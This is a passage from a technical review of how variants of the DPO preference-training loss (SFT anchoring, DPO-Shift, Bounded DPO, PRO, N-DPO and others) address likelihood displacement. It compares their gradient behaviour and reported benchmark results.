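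Pang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that the gap matters more than absolute quality. They trained on 2,000 pairs in which both responses were good and 2,000 in which both were bad, and found little difference. However, the two responses in each pair had identical ratings, so the labels were close to arbitrary. The test shows that good text helps DPO little without a meaningful preference, which is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results.

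Even the low-over-worst pairs doubled the starting model's win rate, from 12.7% to 25.8%. This supports the idea behind delta learning, that a model can learn from a contrast between two mediocre responses. But with prompts from Open Assistant 2, the same kind of pair lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 66.5%.

Better preferred responses do not necessarily prevent displacement, and they can make it more harmful, because the model then assigns less probability to text worth imitating. They can also fail to help at all, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found when they used answers that GPT-4-turbo had written from scratch.

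## Which changes to the loss prevent it, and at what cost?

DPO pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with equal strength, and many remedies make these strengths unequal. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues extend gradient entanglement to such losses. Let R be the strength of the upward push divided by the strength of the downward one. To a first approximation:

- the preferred response becomes more likely if ⟨g+, g−⟩ < R · ‖g+‖²;
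- the dispreferred response becomes less likely if ⟨g+, g−⟩ < ‖g−‖² / R.

Raising R makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. When the cosine between the two gradients is 0.85, as on the TL;DR summaries, both conditions hold only if g− is between 0.85R and 1.18R times as long as g+. In DPO, R is 1. A larger R suits pairs whose dispreferred gradient is longer, but if R is too large, both responses become more likely.

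### Anchoring the preferred response

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term on the preferred response:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y+|x)

Cho and colleagues trace the added loss term to three papers from 2024, including *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* by Richard Pang and colleagues and NVIDIA's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model. The term grows without limit as the preferred response's probability goes to zero, so it rules out the degenerate solutions.

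The SFT term also raises R to 1 + α/(βw), where α is the term's weight and w is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, R is 21 at the start of training and 85 once the implicit-reward gap reaches 2. At a cosine of 0.85, the first step lowers the dispreferred response's probability only if that response's gradient is at least about 18 times as long as the preferred one's. Training is mostly SFT at these settings, and becomes more so as the model learns to rank the pair. With α at 0.01, R starts at 1.2, and Cho and colleagues find that the loss behaves much like plain DPO.

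In one experiment, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters was trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, or about 600 pairs. DPO alone lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. Adding an SFT term instead drove the probabilities of preferred responses towards 1 and those of dispreferred responses towards zero. Both models ended up far from the reference model, so in this extreme run the SFT term replaced one kind of overfitting with another.

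DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), intervenes only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. Writing r̂+ and r̂− for the two implicit rewards, the loss is

L = −log σ( r̂+ − r̂− − λ · max(0, −r̂+) )

When r̂+ is positive, this loss is the same as ordinary DPO. When r̂+ is negative, the expression inside σ becomes (1+λ) · r̂+ − r̂−, so R jumps from 1 to 1+λ. In the Qwen run, preferred responses became more likely and the model stayed close to the reference.

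DPO-Positive does not remove the degenerate solutions. Its loss still goes to zero if both probabilities vanish, provided the dispreferred response's log-probability falls more than 1+λ times as fast as the preferred response's. Cho and colleagues also tested the loss on a small network with four prompts and four possible responses to each. The loss stopped preferred responses from losing probability, but for one prompt the preferred response gained almost nothing, and the network failed to suppress some responses outside the data.

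### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the dispreferred response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ( r̂+ − f · r̂− )

This sets R to 1/f. The earlier example of a joint fall had squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. The changes in log-probability for that pair, in the same units, are:

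| f | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.9 | −0.5 | −3.1 | +2.6 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

Lowering f helps the preferred response but slows the growth of the margin. At f = 0.5, the dispreferred response also gains probability, and below f = 0.25 the margin would shrink.

A factor f below 1 also penalises an equal fall in the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, which leaves the standard DPO loss unchanged. If both fall by t, the expression inside σ falls by (1−f) · βt and the loss rises. With f above 1, the loss would fall instead. When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

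Gradients computed for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs show how often the trade-off arises. The inner product was positive for 71% of the pairs. A smaller f helps the preferred response in these pairs and hurts it in the rest. It also slowed the growth of the margin for 82% of all pairs.

Even a slight shift had a large effect on likelihood. With f at 0.95, the model's perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the difference amounts to about 1.4 units per token. Output quality improved much less clearly. Yang and colleagues scored 16 versions of the method on MT-Bench, including some that changed f during training. Seven beat DPO on Llama-3-8B and three did on Qwen2-7B:

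| Version | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the best of 16 versions could easily beat DPO by chance. In a separate comparison, a judge model preferred DPO-Shift when f was close to 1. However, the judge's prompt included the dataset's preferred response and an instruction to consider how close each answer was to it. This favours a method designed to keep that response likely.

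Bounded DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the model can gain by suppressing the dispreferred response. In the loss, it replaces the trained model's probability for that response with a mixture:

π_mix(y−|x) = λ · π(y−|x) + (1−λ) · π_ref(y−|x)

The mixture cannot fall below (1−λ) times the reference probability. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, reducing the dispreferred response's probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the implicit-reward gap. To lower the loss further, the model has to make the preferred response more likely.

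The same floor applies to the preferred response. If the loss on a pair never exceeds its starting value, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to its reference probability must be at least as large as the mixture's, and therefore at least 1−λ. At λ = 0.5, the preferred response can lose at most half its probability. This guarantee assumes a single pair whose loss falls at every step. In training on many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the guarantee does not cover those pairs.

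The method learns little from dispreferred responses. If ρ is the dispreferred response's probability divided by its reference probability, the downward push has a relative strength of λρ / (λρ + 1 − λ). With λ at 0.5, this strength starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.007 once the response's log-probability has fallen by 5, which is an average of 0.025 per token for a 200-token response. After that, training is close to SFT on the preferred response, weighted by how well the model already does on the pair.

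In vision-language models, the two responses often name the same objects correctly and differ in a detail. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that a downward push on the shared words makes a model rely less on the image and more on habits of language, and so describe things that aren't there. Their loss has the form of DPO-Shift, but it calculates the factor during training:

f = (r̂+ − τ) / r̂−, with τ = 0.1 · (n+ + n−)

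Here n+ and n− are the response lengths in tokens, and in practice f stays between 0.3 and 0.95. f is at its upper limit until the implicit-reward gap reaches the target τ, and shrinks once the gap exceeds τ, which weakens the push on the dispreferred response.

For long responses, the relaxation comes too late to matter. When a pair reaches the target, its ordinary DPO weight is about σ(−τ). If the two responses total 20 tokens, τ is 2 and the weight is 0.12. If they total 200 tokens, τ is 20 and the weight is 2 × 10^−9, so training on the pair has almost stopped by then. On long pairs, the method is therefore nearly the same as DPO-Shift with a constant f of 0.95.

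Huang and colleagues trained two InternVL3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 320,000 proprietary pairs. In the run they plot, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose under DPO, then fell back to about +2, while ACPO kept it near +10. Both values are positive, so preferred responses remained more likely than under the reference model, even with DPO. The fall under DPO therefore does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition of likelihood displacement.

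Output quality still differed. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, the 14B model scored 88.5 before training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO. On MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, the corresponding scores were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.57. Because the training data are private, other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

### Giving the loss a finite target

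Under DPO, a pair with one label has no optimal finite margin. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* supplies one by bringing back the separate reward model. Developers train it on the preferences, score both responses in each pair, and fit the language model to the difference:

L = [ ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) − ( r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂) ) ]²

If the rewards differ by 1.5 and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the margin has risen by 15, and it increases if the margin rises further. Distillation therefore prevents an infinite margin, but the loss on a single pair still depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so both can fall by the same amount without changing the loss. The proof that distillation recovers the RLHF optimum requires data that cover every possible response.

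To address this, the paper adds a second term, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Apart from a constant, this is an SFT loss on text sampled from the reference model, so it penalises the policy for making that text unlikely. The paper calls this version pessimistic because it favours the reward function closest to the reference model among those that fit the data about equally well. If a version of the term computed on the labelled pair is added to plain DPO, the optimal margin also becomes finite. The downward push on y− then balances the new term when the pair's weight equals γ/β, which for γ = 0.01 and β = 0.1 means an implicit-reward gap of ln 9 ≈ 2.2.

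The main experiment tests whether these methods resist misleading preference data. An "oracle" reward model relabelled pairs of TL;DR summaries and labelled the longer summary as better in 61% of them. The researchers selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was labelled as better in between 20% and 80% of pairs. They trained a small PaLM 2 model on each set and scored its summaries with the oracle.

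When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO. The best results in this range came from combining five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. Distillation from a single reward model worked best when longer summaries won more than 60% of the time. The pessimistic term without distillation did not improve on the distillation methods.

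The five-model version's designers knew that length was the source of bias and varied it deliberately, but developers may not have that knowledge in practice. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model brought no gain. On a public helpfulness dataset without an artificial bias, the five-model version beat the SFT model in 65.8% of comparisons, only slightly more often than DPO (64.2%). The extra computation is moderate, since developers can score the whole dataset once before training and don't need to generate new text.

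### Accounting for responses outside the pair

Guo and colleagues approximate the full regulariser described earlier in a method called Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO). It treats all unseen responses as a single response H, whose probability is whatever the two labelled responses leave over:

π(H) = 1 − π(y+) − π(y−)

In the version for preference pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with extra comparisons, each of which declares a tie between H and a labelled response. For a single pair, up to a constant factor and a constant term, the loss is

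L = −log σ( r̂+ − r̂− ) + κ · Σ [ −log σ( r̂(y) − r̂(H) ) − log σ( r̂(H) − r̂(y) ) ]

where the sum covers y+ and y−, and κ sets the weight of the ties. For long text, π(H) is almost exactly 1 under both models, so r̂(H) is practically zero. The ties then pull each labelled response back towards its reference probability. A joint fall now raises the loss, and the optimum is finite. With κ at 1, it lies at implicit rewards of about +0.53 and −0.53. At β = 0.1, the preferred response gains 5.3 units of log-probability and the dispreferred one loses 5.3.

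PRO can't control which unseen responses gain probability, because it uses only their total probability. It also adds a setting, the strength of the regulariser. In a test with ratings of individual responses, where the researchers had discarded 99% of the good responses, the win rate ranged from 6% to 57% depending on this setting.

With Pythia-6.9B on HH-RLHF, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell. Under PRO both stayed steady, and preferred responses became more likely. Guo and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result across several values of β:

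| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.87 | 2.4% |
| DPO | 18.4% | 19.8% | 5.52 | 19.2% |
| PRO, preference pairs | 20.2% | 19.6% | 6.06 | 29.0% |

The largest gain was on IFEval. But KTO and NCA, two losses that score each response separately instead of contrasting the pair, also reached about 26% on it. Restoring the regulariser is therefore not the only way to get most of that gain.

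SquaredPO is the loss that Pipano and colleagues derive from the penalty function ½(log t)². If t+ and t− are the ratios of the two responses' probabilities to their reference probabilities, it is

L = −log σ( β · (log t+)/t+ − β · (log t−)/t− )

This loss replaces DPO's single β with a separate value for each response: β divided by the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Pipano and colleagues argue that this strengthens the regularisation on a preferred response as it loses probability.

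The formula suggests another explanation, that the loss saturates very early. Suppose the preferred response hasn't changed and the dispreferred one has lost five units of log-probability. With β at 0.01, the expression inside σ is already 7.4 and the pair's weight is below 0.001. Under DPO, the margin would have to rise by 742 to reach the same point. On the preferred side, (log t+)/t+ peaks when t+ is e, so making that response more than about 2.7 times as likely doesn't lower the loss any further, and for a long response a change of that size is negligible.

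SquaredPO avoided the collapse that DPO suffered when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on the TL;DR summaries, but it barely improved on the starting model. Its win rate against that model was 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0% after one, two and four passes. After one pass, its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench were almost the same as DPO's. Pipano and colleagues did not tune β for the new loss, and a smaller value might let the model learn more.

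### Keeping the pair's total probability constant

Im and colleagues add a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses changes in either direction:

λ · ( log [ ( p̄(y+) + p̄(y−) ) / ( p̄_ref(y+) + p̄_ref(y−) ) ] )²

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, which prevents length from dominating. If p̄ starts at 0.3 for both responses, the penalty is zero when the two values move to 0.4 and 0.2, and 0.48λ when they move to 0.2 and 0.1. The resulting method, N-DPO, also divides the log-probabilities in the DPO loss by response length.

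Im and colleagues justify the penalty by noting that a model's probabilities must add up to 1. That requirement applies to all responses together, so the combined probability of two particular responses can change, and it ought to fall if both are worse than what the model usually writes.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, N-DPO kept preferred responses at about their original likelihood. The change was concentrated in the outlier tokens described earlier, which lost far less probability than under DPO, while the overall distribution of token changes was nearly the same. Im and colleagues attribute this to the penalty's gradient, which they say is inversely proportional to a token's probability. This overstates the effect, because the gradient with respect to a token's own logit is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and almost 1 for one with probability 10^−7. The unlikely token's correction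 is therefore ten times as large, not millions of times.

The penalty is less reliable with SimPO, a loss that drops the reference model from the reward and compares average log-probabilities per token. Adding the penalty slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate for two of three models. For the third, OLMo-7B, instruction following improved, but the average score on general benchmarks fell 4.8 points below its starting value, compared with a fall of 0.7 points for SimPO alone.

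### Rescaling the update

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest correcting the gradients directly. If each gradient is divided by its own length before the subtraction, the step follows g+/‖g+‖ − g−/‖g−‖. With c for the cosine between them, the changes in log-probability are proportional to

+‖g+‖ · (1 − c) for the preferred response

−‖g−‖ · (1 − c) for the dispreferred response

Since c is at most 1, to a first approximation the preferred response never loses probability and the dispreferred one never gains any. This choice sets R to ‖g−‖/‖g+‖, which always satisfies both opening conditions when c is positive, whereas a fixed f or α can satisfy them only for some pairs.

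In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, the changes are +0.33 and −0.5, compared with −1 and −4 under DPO. But the method needs the length of each gradient separately, which takes more computation than a single gradient of the loss. Progress is also slow when the responses are very similar, because 1 − c is small. The guarantee covers only one pair at a time.

Their other proposal, Sparse Preference Optimization, masks tokens and uses a penalty to keep the selection small. In the earlier example of "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", an ideal mask would keep only the first word of each, so the shared word would no longer contribute to the overlap between the gradients. Choosing the mask is difficult because a token that looks incidental may be the one that made the response better.

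### Does a higher likelihood mean better output?

The experiments by Im and colleagues offer the most direct comparison, because they trained three models on UltraFeedback with several of these losses. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change in points on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
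|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |

N-DPO had the best win rate on all three models and lowered the benchmark scores less than DPO did. Some of its gain may come from length normalisation, although Im and colleagues report that the full method did better than normalisation alone. DPO-Positive preserved the benchmark scores but did not improve instruction following.

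The SFT term did worst on Llama, where the win rate fell far below its starting value, probably in part because most of UltraFeedback's preferred responses come from weaker models. The Llama model trained with the SFT term had learned to imitate preferred responses but not what distinguished them from the others: it gave the preferred response the higher implicit reward in only 38% of UltraFeedback's evaluation pairs, compared with 75% after DPO.

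Cho and colleagues reached a more favourable result for the SFT term. They had already run SFT on preferred responses before the preference stage, so the added term asked for less of a change. Their scores were:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
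| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO came first in every column, but by small margins, and Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. With 541 IFEval prompts, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is close to the method's lead over DPO.

The newer losses have hardly been compared with one another. Huang and colleagues tested ACPO against DPO-Shift on the same data and found that preferred responses gained about twice as much implicit reward under ACPO. But Yang and colleagues compared DPO-Shift only with DPO, Guo and colleagues compared PRO with DPO, KTO and NCA, and the main tests of SquaredPO used one model and one dataset. These experiments don't show which of N-DPO, Bounded DPO and PRO is best for a given task.

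Making preferred responses more likely does not always improve the model. In the DPO-Shift experiments, setting f to 0.5 made preferred responses far more likely than DPO did, but it produced the lowest MT-Bench scores of all the versions on both models. The best scores came from values of f much closer to 1, which preserve most of the contrast between preferred and rejected responses.

The SFT term may work better for preserving refusals than for general instructions. It prevented the drop in refusals in the experiment described earlier, but performed poorly on general instructions with Llama. The main experiments on the newer losses measure instruction following, summaries, mathematics or visual questions, and none includes a refusal rate.
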